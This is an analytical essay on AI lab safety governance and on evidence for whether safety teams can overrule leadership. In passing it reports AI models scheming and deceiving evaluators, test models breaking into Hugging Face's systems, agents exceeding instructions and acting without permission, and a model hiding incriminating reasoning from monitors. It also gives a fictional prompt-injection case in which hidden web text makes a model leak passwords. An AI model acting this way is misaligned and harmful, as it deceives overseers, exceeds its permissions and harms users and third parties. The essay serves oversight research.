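Microsoft staff must refer an AI project to the company's Sensitive Uses programme if the project could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) says the programme had received more than 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases concerned generative AI, so the number of submissions may have risen because Microsoft was building far more generative AI products. The totals show that the reviewers have plenty of work, but they don't separate approvals from conditions and refusals, or show whether anyone had to follow the reviewers' decisions.

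Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote in *Google AI Principles updates, six months in* (2018) that the company had completed more than 100 reviews. He said that most projects fitted its principles, and that Google had modified some and held back a small number, including a general-purpose facial recognition service. These are the right categories to report, but Walker didn't say how many projects were modified or held back, or whether anyone at Google had pressed to sell the facial recognition service.

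*Money, mimicry and mind control* (Dave and Dastin, 2021), a Reuters report, described how Google's cloud business considered helping a financial firm decide whom to lend money to. After weeks of discussion, an internal committee turned the project down because the system might repeat biases about race and gender. Google also blocked new features for analysing emotions, and Microsoft restricted software that imitates voices. The account of the lending case identifies the proposal, the reviewers, their reason and the outcome, so it is reasonable to credit the review with stopping the project. But the panels at these companies consisted of executives and other leaders, and losing one customer's contract matters little to Google. The case is evidence that reviewers could overrule people who wanted a sale, but it is little evidence of how a dispute with the chief executive would end.

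A refusal is harder to credit to the reviewers when an executive announces it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in 2019 that the company had declined to supply a California police force with facial recognition for officers' cars and body cameras. Smith had been publicly calling for regulation of the technology since the previous year, so he may have refused the sale without prompting from reviewers. All these examples are several years old and concern ethics reviews of particular uses, so they are weak guides to how the same companies would treat a safety objection to their most capable model.

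Labs sometimes describe an objection in the documents they publish with a new model. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's testing, said that the outside evaluator Apollo Research had found high rates of scheming and deception in an early version and advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version, in which it believed it had largely fixed the problem. Labs rarely make both the objection and the change public. However, Apollo isn't part of Anthropic's safety function, and labs routinely keep training early versions, so it isn't clear that anyone wanted to release the one Apollo tested. OpenAI's account of its 2026 delays, by contrast, doesn't identify who asked for them.

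None of these records shows the safety function prevailing over leadership's stated wishes. That isn't strong evidence that it never happens, because a company that publishes only totals and selected examples would show no such case even if one had occurred.

### A minimum escalation log

A lab could supply most of the missing evidence by keeping a short record of each disagreement. The record has to include the proposal as it stood before the safety function commented, so that reviewers can measure how much it changed. It also has to include leadership's view before the decision, because otherwise reviewers can't tell whether leadership and the safety function disagreed.

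The log should also show who objected and how firmly. US presidents leave a similar record because the White House issues written statements on pending bills. For George W. Bush's presidency, the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* lists 24 threats in the president's own name. Eight of those bills reached his desk, and he vetoed seven. In another 94 cases, the statement said only that advisers would recommend a veto. Seventeen of those bills reached his desk, and he vetoed one.

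The researchers counted threats rather than bills, so a bill that drew two threats appears twice. Bills that failed after a threat might have failed anyway, since Congress abandons most bills. But the difference between the two kinds of threat is large enough that a lab's records should include a field for the strength of an objection, to distinguish "We have some concerns" from "I will not approve this."

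The entry below is fictional, as are the company and its model, Heron 3.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Public release of Heron 3, including a feature that lets it operate the user's web browser |
| First proposal | 3 March: release everything to all paying customers on 24 March |
| Who wanted it | The head of product; the chief executive had promised investors the date |
| Objection | 9 March, head of safety: in 70 of 500 tests, hidden text on a web page made the model send out the user's passwords |
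| What the objector asked for, and how firmly | No browser feature until the attack works in fewer than 5 of 500 tests, then weekly outside testing; "I will not approve it otherwise" |
| Leadership's view before the decision | 11 March, chief executive, in writing: release on time with a warning to users |
| Who decided | The board's safety committee, 16 March |
| Outcome | Delay with a condition: the browser feature waits for a successful retest, and the rest goes ahead on 24 March |
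| Objections overruled | The committee required monthly outside testing, not weekly |
| Other causes of the change | Engineers were already a week late with the browser feature |
| What happened afterwards | 21 April: feature released after the attack worked in 3 of 500 tests. 5 May: internal audit confirmed that customers had the version tested |

With the board's support, the head of safety held back part of the Heron 3 launch, which the chief executive wanted to go ahead in full. Outsiders would not have noticed a veto, because they would have seen Heron 3 arrive on time in March and gain a new feature in April. The feature came out four weeks after the planned date, but the engineers were themselves a week late, so her objection delayed it by about three weeks. The entry should also record that she lost on weekly testing.

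A record of a launch that the safety function held back against the chief executive's written wishes is far better evidence of a real veto than a count of launches that product teams altered after a safety review. Suppose 95% of labs with a real veto and 80% of labs with an empty one could show several altered launches. The likelihood ratio would be only about 1.2. If 40% of labs with a real veto and 4% of labs with an empty one could show a launch held back against the chief executive's written wishes, the ratio would be 10.

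The proposer should file the first version of a proposal before any safety reviewer comments on it, and nobody should be able to edit that version later. The surveillance court similarly keeps its lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes on every application, so that the next judge can see earlier judges' concerns. Whoever inspects a lab's log should be able to compare its entries with the original emails and test results.

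### How the counts can mislead

A lab that wanted to look careful could produce impressive totals without lying. Suppose it reports 200 referrals in a year and changes to 80 of the proposals, or 40%. Fifty of the changes are corrections to documentation. Another 20 are monitoring tools that the product teams had already planned and then listed as safety conditions. The review changed the substance of only ten proposals, and leadership had opposed the change in two of them, so only those two cases help an assessor judge whether the reviewers have real authority.

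Product teams can also inflate their first proposals. In the earlier bargaining example, where launches ran from 0 to 10, a leadership that wants a launch at 6 could file a plan for 10 and let the committee cut it back. The log would show a large concession, even though leadership got the launch it wanted. Older documents can reveal this, for example by showing that the company booked computing power and signed contracts for a launch at 6 before it filed the plan for 10.

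A rising rate of changes is ambiguous even in an accurate log. The surveillance court modified or denied, at least in part, about 26% of surveillance and search applications in 2024 and 39% in 2025. The judges may have become stricter, or the government may have sent them worse applications. To find out which, an assessor would have to read a sample from each year and judge how many applications should have been approved as written.

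Unrecorded conversations are the hardest problem, because they can hide both successes and failures of safety oversight. The monarch and the prime minister meet every week without a record, so a conversation there could change a bill without leaving a trace. At a lab, a safety researcher might privately persuade a product manager to drop a dangerous feature, or an executive might privately persuade the head of safety not to object, and neither would appear in the log. If outsiders judge the company by its number of overruled objections, the executive has a new reason to dissuade the head of safety before she records an objection. A lab can reduce the problem by requiring a one-line entry whenever safety staff tell a proposer that they would oppose a plan, and another whenever they drop an objection. The second entry should name the last person who talked to them.

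## Silence among those who propose and those who object

An escalation log can record only the disagreements that somebody raises. In the fictional Heron 3 case, the head of safety refused to approve a browser feature that had failed a security test. Suppose instead that the product manager had heard about the test, expected her to refuse, and removed the feature before submitting the plan. Or suppose the head of safety had expected the chief executive to launch the feature anyway, and had approved it without objecting. In both cases the log would show an approval and no objection.

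Both people would have kept quiet because of what they expected someone else to do, as Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions predicts. But the product manager's silence suggests that the veto is real, while the head of safety's suggests that it is empty. The lawyers who told Deloitte about mergers their clients had abandoned were describing silence like the product manager's. Research on employees who don't speak up mostly concerns silence like the head of safety's. Employees have many reasons for keeping quiet, and only some of those reasons are evidence about a veto.

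### Why employees keep concerns to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes at a large city university. The employees worked in finance, consulting, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries. The interviews lasted 25 to 45 minutes and covered whether the employees felt comfortable taking problems to their bosses, whether they could recall a time when they had felt unable to, and why. Thirty-four (85%) recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise, and only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

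Most gave several reasons for staying silent. Thirty percent feared a label such as "troublemaker", and 27.5% feared damaging relationships they needed to do their jobs. A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing a promotion or their job, and 20% wanted to protect someone else.

Of these reasons for silence, futility is the most useful for judging a veto. A safety researcher who expects an objection to change nothing is predicting who would win a conflict case. Fear of punishment shows that managers can punish someone for objecting, even if the objection would succeed. The wish to spare a colleague's feelings could silence someone even at a lab whose safety head can stop any launch.

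The interviews weren't about safety, and many of the unspoken issues concerned pay or an incompetent colleague. The respondents had also volunteered for what the researchers described as a study of speaking to superiors, so the 85% figure isn't an estimate for safety engineers. It suggests, though, that "Have you ever kept a concern to yourself?" is a poor survey question, because most people at almost any company would answer yes.

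Silence also spreads among colleagues. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had been rebuffed themselves, but others had only seen it happen to someone else. One punished objection could therefore silence a whole safety team, though an assessor looking for reprisals would find only one case. In a later laboratory experiment and two surveys of employees, Morrison and two other colleagues found evidence that a sense of powerlessness is a root cause of silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*.

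### The veto that everyone held on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing from Transocean. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days. Both companies had stop-work programmes that gave every employee a veto over dangerous work. The official investigators listed the crew's failure to stop work as a contributing cause (*Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2011).

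Fear seems the obvious explanation. Five weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Transocean had commissioned a confidential survey from Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects ships and rigs. Its two inspectors held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers on the rig, according to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of New York Times reporting. Energy Voice reports that about 54% of the Deepwater Horizon workers feared reprisals for reporting problems, compared with 43% across the four rigs in the survey. The workers responded before the disaster, so hindsight can't have affected their answers.

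But the crew acted as they did on the day mainly because they misread the warning signs. BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), from the US offshore regulator, describes a test of whether the cement in the well would hold back oil and gas. The crew found a pressure difference that should have alarmed them. They discussed it, ran a second test on a different pipe, watched for 30 minutes without seeing any flow, and explained the difference away as a "bladder effect". At about 7:45 p.m. they decided that the well had passed. They then missed further signs until 9:42, about eight minutes before the explosion.

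EHS Today (2011) reports that the investigators found no evidence that the crew knew about the multiple anomalies of the last two days. BP had also failed to tell Transocean about the risks that BP's own decisions had added. Fear may have discouraged somebody from questioning the strange test result, but the survey can't show that it did, and anyone who thought the well was sound would have had no objection to suppress.

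The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) found that most frontline workers on the rig had said they were comfortable identifying hazards. Their supervisors were less sure, and one remarked that "they don't know what they don't know". A safety researcher at an AI lab who never saw the worst test results could likewise say truthfully that she had never held back an objection. An assessor therefore also has to ask what she saw.

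A badly designed veto can also lead people to avoid noticing danger. After the blowout, US regulators required offshore companies to give every worker the authority and the responsibility to stop dangerous work. The board objected that a worker could now be criticized for stopping and blamed for not stopping, and might try not to notice certain activities. British rules impose no such duty on safety representatives, and Norwegian law protects them from liability for losses when they halt work. If a lab holds its safety head responsible for every harm she failed to prevent, but doesn't protect her when a delay proves unnecessary, she has a reason not to order an extra test.

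### The people who certify Boeing's aircraft

Boeing is a closer comparison because the objectors there are specialists. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to about 1,000 Boeing employees, who approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. The law requires them to act independently of Boeing, even though it pays them, and Boeing has asked them several times whether they can do so.

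| Survey | Who ran it | Replies | Perceived pressure or interference | Feared consequences of reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | More than 500 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022 | Outside firm hired by Boeing | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

The percentages for 2016 come from a letter by the House committee chairs DeFazio and Larsen, and those for the later years from Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*. The Wall Street Journal's report on the survey adds that more than 80% of respondents in 2016 were confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with undue pressure. Since this 80% and the 29% who feared the consequences of reporting add up to 109%, at least 9% of respondents trusted the procedures and were still afraid to use them. A lab that asks its staff only whether they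 know how to raise a concern won't find these people.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing's engineers had failed to flag the fatal flaws. The 2016 survey shows that the company had evidence of pressure on its certifiers about two years before the first crash, but not that any engineer saw a flaw and kept quiet about it.

The fall between 2019 and 2022 is hard to interpret because a different organisation ran the later survey, using questions it had developed with the FAA. The 2019 figure for pressure is also uncertain, since Gates, in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*, gives it as 44%. Between the two surveys, the FAA itself questioned a sample of the certifiers, and 35% described concerns about their independence. HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* notes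 that it was unclear how many people the regulator had interviewed, or how well they represented the rest.

Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who designed the 2022 survey, told Gates that about 20% of employees at any large multinational typically report a fear of retaliation. Boeing's 24% is only slightly higher, so it doesn't prove that the company was unusually bad. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called it a terrible result. Soltes's benchmark covers employees in general, most of whom seldom have to refuse anything, whereas the certifiers' job is to refuse unsafe designs. Dostert therefore has the better argument about whether the arrangement was safe.

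An expert panel ordered by Congress explained more fully how the pressure worked in the FAA's 2024 *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each. It concluded that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation by moving the certifiers into a separate organisation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that determine furloughs. Some certifiers said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for.

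Some certifying engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, despite the formal change. An employee's ordinary manager, who influenced her pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of her certification work. Managers sometimes had to investigate safety reports from within their own chain of command. Staff doubted that Boeing's anonymous reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but the panel couldn't trace how managers handled those reports.

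The panel didn't publish how many people described each problem, so its findings are better evidence of how retaliation could happen than of how often it did. They suggest an assessor at an AI lab should ask safety staff who actually sets their pay and priorities, and compare the answers with the organisation chart.

### What staff at AI labs can say, and to whom

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. In its documents, it threatened to take back vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, if they refused. After Vox reported the terms, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in the documents. The company dropped the terms, released most former employees from the promise, and later published a policy on how staff can raise concerns.

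Few former OpenAI employees complained in public before May 2024, but under the old exit terms, those who did stood to lose a large share of their wealth. They would probably have kept quiet whether leadership respected the safety function or ignored it, so their silence is little evidence either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1). An assessor of any lab should ask for the exit agreements before drawing a conclusion from its former employees' silence.

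In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn". They wanted an end to non-disparagement agreements that bar criticism about risk, and an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. This illustrates a general difficulty, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have punished them. Current employees have the most recent knowledge, but they also have the most to lose by speaking openly.

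Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given legal protection to some of these people, the employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who has used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

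The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks by having companies disclose their practices and enabling government to verify what they say. Reports from staff can supply evidence that a company would not have chosen to disclose. But the protection is narrow. A product manager who learns that an executive bypassed the safety team may not be in the covered group, and a safety researcher's doubts about an ordinary launch may not involve a catastrophic risk. The law also protects the person who objects but does not make the objection binding.

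The number of reports is ambiguous in the same way as the number of vetoes. A year without reports could mean that staff saw nothing wrong, that they settled their concerns in ordinary meetings, or that, as at Boeing, they didn't trust the channel. It would help to know whether staff use the channel for small matters, because if it receives twenty minor complaints a year and none about launches, people at least trust it enough to use it.

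The frontier labs don't appear to have published anything like Boeing's surveys for their safety staff, so outsiders have to rely mostly on individual statements, many of them from people who have left.

### What a resignation can show

OpenAI has lost several safety leaders in 2026, and outsiders often read such departures as protests. A safety researcher may resign because leadership overruled her, but she may also have a better offer, a new baby or a plan to start a company. If she leaves over a lost dispute, her departure is evidence that someone at the lab was willing to object and that the objection failed.

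Her reasons help only if they are specific. "I objected to this launch on this date, and the chief executive went ahead" describes a conflict case that an assessor can check. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained about computing power, but his complaint was less useful for this purpose because he didn't describe a particular dispute.

Resignations also distort surveys of the people who remain. Suppose four members of a ten-person safety team have withheld a serious objection in the past year. If three of those four resign, a survey of the remaining seven will find one person who withheld an objection, or 14%, down from 40%. Leadership could present this as progress, although the only change is that three of the people who withheld objections have left. A journalist who interviewed only those three would get a figure of 100%. The assessor needs to hear from both groups and to know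 how many people were on the team at the start of the year.

Product staff leave too, and hardly anyone asks them about safety. If an engineer quits because the safety team held up her project for the third time, that is evidence that the veto has some force. Exit interviews with product staff may therefore be as informative as those with safety staff, and product staff have less reason to overstate the strength of safety oversight.

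### Asking about the last time

The two silences are easiest to separate by asking each group about the most recent thing it abandoned.

| Question | Whom to ask | Answer that suggests a real veto | Answer that suggests an empty veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the last plan you dropped or changed before a safety review, and why? | Product staff and executives | "Safety would have refused it, and the refusal would have held" | "None. We submit what we want to launch" |
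| What was the last serious objection you dropped or softened, and why? | Safety staff | "The engineers ran another test and I was wrong" | "The date was fixed and nobody would have listened" |
| If you had gone ahead, who would have decided, and how? | Both | "The committee, and it would have said no" | "The chief executive, and it would have launched" |

Asking people about the last time they held back a proposal or an objection makes it harder for them to choose a flattering example, and the date shows roughly how often this happens. The assessor should then ask for something written at the time, such as an early draft of the plan or a message to a colleague. Comparing the two groups' answers about the same launch is especially useful. If the product team remembers a smooth review and two safety researchers separately remember deciding not to object, the absence of a recorded dispute is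 a bad sign for the veto's authority.

Even an empty veto can deter junior staff, so a plan dropped by an executive is stronger evidence that the veto has real authority than one dropped by a junior manager. A dropped objection doesn't necessarily show that the veto lacks authority, because safety staff also drop objections for good reasons. A team that never did so would probably be raising too many weak ones.

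Invented figures can illustrate how much the details of a silence matter. If 85% of labs with a real veto and 95% of labs with an empty one have someone on the safety staff who has kept a concern quiet, finding such a person has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 and should barely change the assessor's estimate. If the assessor would find a researcher who dropped a serious objection in the past year because she expected the chief executive to overrule it at 20% of labs with a real veto and 60% of labs with an empty one, the ratio is 0.33. An assessor who began at even odds and found such a researcher should now give the veto a 25% chance of being real.

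### How fear and missing answers bias the results

The people who don't answer a survey may be the ones who are most afraid, or simply busy and content. If a share $r$ of the staff reply and a share $f$ of those replies report fear, the share $F$ of all staff who are afraid could lie anywhere in the range

$$r f \;\le\; F \;\le\; r f + (1-r).$$

This puts the share of Boeing's certifiers who were afraid at 22% to 62% in 2019 and 17% to 46% in 2022. The ranges overlap, so the replies alone can't prove that fear declined, but a decline is still likely. If the people who didn't reply were twice as likely to be afraid as those who did in both years, the true shares would have been about 52% and 31%. The decline would disappear only if the people who didn't reply had become much more fearful while those who did became less so.

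Survey results from a small team are much less certain. If 12 of a lab's 20 safety staff reply and three report a suppressed objection, the share among all 20 could be anywhere from 15% to 55%.

The range also assumes that people tell the truth. A frightened employee may reply but deny being afraid, particularly if the company sorts the answers by location and job function, as Boeing appeared to do. In a lab's small biology team, that could identify her. Some Boeing employees told the FAA panel that company lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. A safety officer may also be ashamed to admit that she saw a danger and approved the launch. Product staff may be tempted to say they dropped a project for safety reasons, because that sounds better than admitting it didn't work. Unless corrected, these biases make the veto look stronger than it is, though angry former employees may bias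 the answers the other way.

Questions about a team are less threatening than questions about oneself. *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that in May 2024 Boeing asked about 2,100 manufacturing staff whether they agreed that schedule pressures did not cause their team to lower its standards. Staff could report a problem without admitting that they had personally lowered a standard, and only 47% answered favourably.

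A coin toss can give respondents stronger protection. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No single "yes" reveals that person's true answer, but if a share $s$ of the group says yes, the true share is about $2s - 1$. If 65% say yes, the estimate is 30%. The standard error would be about 3 percentage points among 1,000 Boeing certifiers, but about 21 points among 20 safety researchers, which is too large to be of much use.

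Confidential interviews by an outsider are the better choice for a team that small. The lab should confirm in writing beforehand that no exit agreement or confidentiality clause prevents current or former staff from answering, and its lawyers should give the assessor a copy of anything they tell the interviewees.

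## What the publicised stops of 2026 show

Confidential interviews can uncover unrecorded objections, but stops that a company announces are easier to find. Between April and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, restricted or delayed launches, and cancelled a model. For each stop, an assessor should ask who objected, who decided, whether leadership wanted to go ahead, what the company lost by stopping, and what happened next. The companies have said a fair amount about what they lost and what happened next, but very little about who objected or whether any executive wanted to go ahead.

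### Executive restraint and a veto

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". A chief executive who reads bad test results and decides to wait is willing to hold the model back, which is executive restraint. A safety function has a veto if it can require him to wait when he has read the same results and wants to launch.

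Voluntary restraint can make a model as safe as a veto would, but it lasts only as long as the chief executive stays cautious. A lab can announce either one with the same press release, so an assessor needs to estimate how likely leadership was to stop without being forced to.

Let $a$ be the probability that leadership would have stopped the model by itself. Let $c$ be the probability that the holder of a real veto would have objected and prevailed if leadership had wanted to proceed. At a lab with an empty veto only leadership stops models, so a stop has probability $a$. At a lab with a real veto it has probability $a + (1-a)c$. If leaders are equally cautious at both labs, the likelihood ratio of a stop is

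$$\frac{a + (1-a)c}{a} = 1 + c\,\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

If $c$ is 50% and leadership was 90% likely to stop anyway, the ratio is 1.06, and an assessor who began at even odds moves from 50% to 51%. With the same $c$, if leadership was only 20% likely to stop, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises to 75%. The ratio can't exceed $1/a$, even if the veto holder always objects and always wins. A stop that leadership probably wanted is therefore weak evidence of a veto, even if it was dramatic. The values of $a$ below are rough judgements from the public record, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

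### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems and expanded its monitoring. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls, but held back certain larger runs of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results, until it had set higher safety and security standards for them. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

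The public objections came from outside OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes several experts who thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's policy called for a halt to development. A company spokesperson told her that the review of the incident had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". By that account, Zico Kolter's committee had a part in the review, but the statement doesn't show what part, if any, it had in the decision to pause.

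Almost any company would stop and check its systems after its product had attacked another firm, so $a$ for the two-week pause is probably about 90%. The longer hold is slightly better evidence, because it outlasted the emergency and held back runs that OpenAI needed for future versions of Astra. Somebody must have insisted on the higher standard while those runs were on hold, though it could have been an executive. An $a$ of 80% for this hold gives a ratio of about 1.13.

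OpenAI delayed Astra's release over the same weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported in August that the company "cannot rule out" Critical abilities and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The delay would be good evidence that OpenAI's written rules have force if the framework made executives stop when they would rather have continued. The company acted on a suspicion, before concluding that Astra was Critical, which is some evidence that it did. But it had not publicly applied the same label to the models that broke into Hugging Face, and if executives can choose when a rule applies, the rule doesn't constrain them much.

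Astra came out on 3 September, less than a month after the August announcement. After the delay, OpenAI could point to an improvement. In a simulated test based on the incident, its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI's stops were partial, and they cost it money. The company at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and it paid for extra monitoring of what the model did for customers.

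OpenAI also reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there, which would make it harder to monitor. Somebody decided that this did not justify a longer delay. If a safety researcher objected and lost, that dispute would be better evidence about the safety function's authority than the delay itself.

Outside testers were less reassured than OpenAI. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in late September that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The institute and the company used different tests, so both results can be right, but OpenAI alone had judged when the delay could end.

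### The second training pause and the cancelled model

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again in the week before 28 September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had just disclosed cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that it set itself and would judge itself. Leadership had strong reasons to pause even without a safety objection, so $a$ is again about 90%.

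OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the launch. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, the head of safety, who said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. She said it would also push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and would sometimes use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

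Of the stops in 2026, this one by OpenAI is the best evidence that a safety function had real authority. According to Beaumont, OpenAI acted on concerns its researchers had raised, and Jain gave their reasons. The company had already planned a launch date. No public scandal involved this particular model, so OpenAI could have launched it without outsiders knowing about the poor results. The decision also risked losing customers, since Jackson reports that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

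The record doesn't show what the executives wanted once they had seen the tests. The plan for an October launch shows that they wanted the model if it turned out well. Sam Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown by then and may have needed no persuading. Jain's interview doesn't show that she made the decision either, because a head of safety would naturally explain a safety decision whoever made it. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made".

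The way the news came out adds little evidence. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal reported it, but Jain had given the Journal an interview, so the story was not a leak that the company tried to prevent. Reece presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the article so that developers would not expect the model at the conference.

OpenAI also said it would build later versions on the same base model, and it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, less than two months after the earliest date GPT-6.1 could have appeared under the old plan. Cameron and McCarty's theory predicts this sequence from a working veto over a flagship model, but an engineering team that drops a bad version and fixes it would produce the same sequence. An $a$ of 50% seems fair, which gives a ratio of 1.5 and moves an assessor from 50% to 60%.

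### What Anthropic delayed

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities, to selected organisations. It released a safer version in June, and its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. A restricted release is a partial stop, and leadership seems to have fully supported restricting Mythos Preview. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since used the model as perhaps the most emblematic example of how powerful and risky AI has become. He builds his case for regulation on its dangers, so he probably didn't have to be forced to restrict it.

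Press reports differed on what Anthropic stopped in November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a public release and limits on employees' use of the model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported a pause in releases. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported a delay to training.

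Amodei's essay describes three separate stops, and the six-week delay was to training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage. Anthropic put off "the pretraining of our next model" until January, at least six weeks later than planned, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, so a model that has yet to start it is far from release. In a different passage, which Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing.

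The training delay was almost certainly executive restraint, and an $a$ of 90% is, if anything, too low. Amodei had been arguing in public for a slowdown since September, and he writes that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's policy probably didn't require it, because the policy doesn't oblige the company to delay when it is in a close race with less careful rivals, and Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Going further than the rules require is to the executives' credit, but it doesn't show what the Responsible Scaling Officer could do if the executives changed their minds.

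The paused launches drew less attention, but they are better evidence. Someone at Anthropic tested the classifiers and found them below the standard the company thought more capable models needed, and launch dates moved as a result. The safety finding had a commercial cost, and product managers may well have argued about it. With $a$ at 70%, the ratio is about 1.2. An assessor with access to Anthropic's records should ask about these launches before asking about the famous six weeks.

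It is also unclear how far the six weeks set Anthropic back. If rivals are three months apart, six weeks is nearly half of the gap. But one commenter on the LessWrong post said that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little time relative to its main competitor. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a batch of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. A training schedule from before the decision would show whether that was already the plan.

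The staff transfers are harder to dismiss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These transfers should slow the company for much longer than six weeks.

### Publicity, and how investors reacted

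Some people think such announcements are mostly advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound powerful and makes the company sound responsible for holding it back. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

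On 30 November, Anthropic's eleventh day on the stock market, its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's essay, and closed 15.9% higher. This seemed to prove the cynics right, because a sacrifice doesn't usually make shareholders richer the same day.

But one day's share price can't isolate the effect of the delay. Rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and investors may have been buying because of them. Anthropic's leaders also had to decide before they knew how the market would respond, and the most recent signs were bad. In September Jackson had reported that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, and had linked to news of a fall in Asian chip stocks. An executive who had read that would have had some reason to expect a pause to lower the share price.

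The September fall in chip stocks is a poor measure of what OpenAI's stops cost the company, and does not prove that they cost it anything. Chipmakers lose sales if AI companies train less, whether or not the company that paused ends up better off. Anthropic may have made a sacrifice even though its shares rose.

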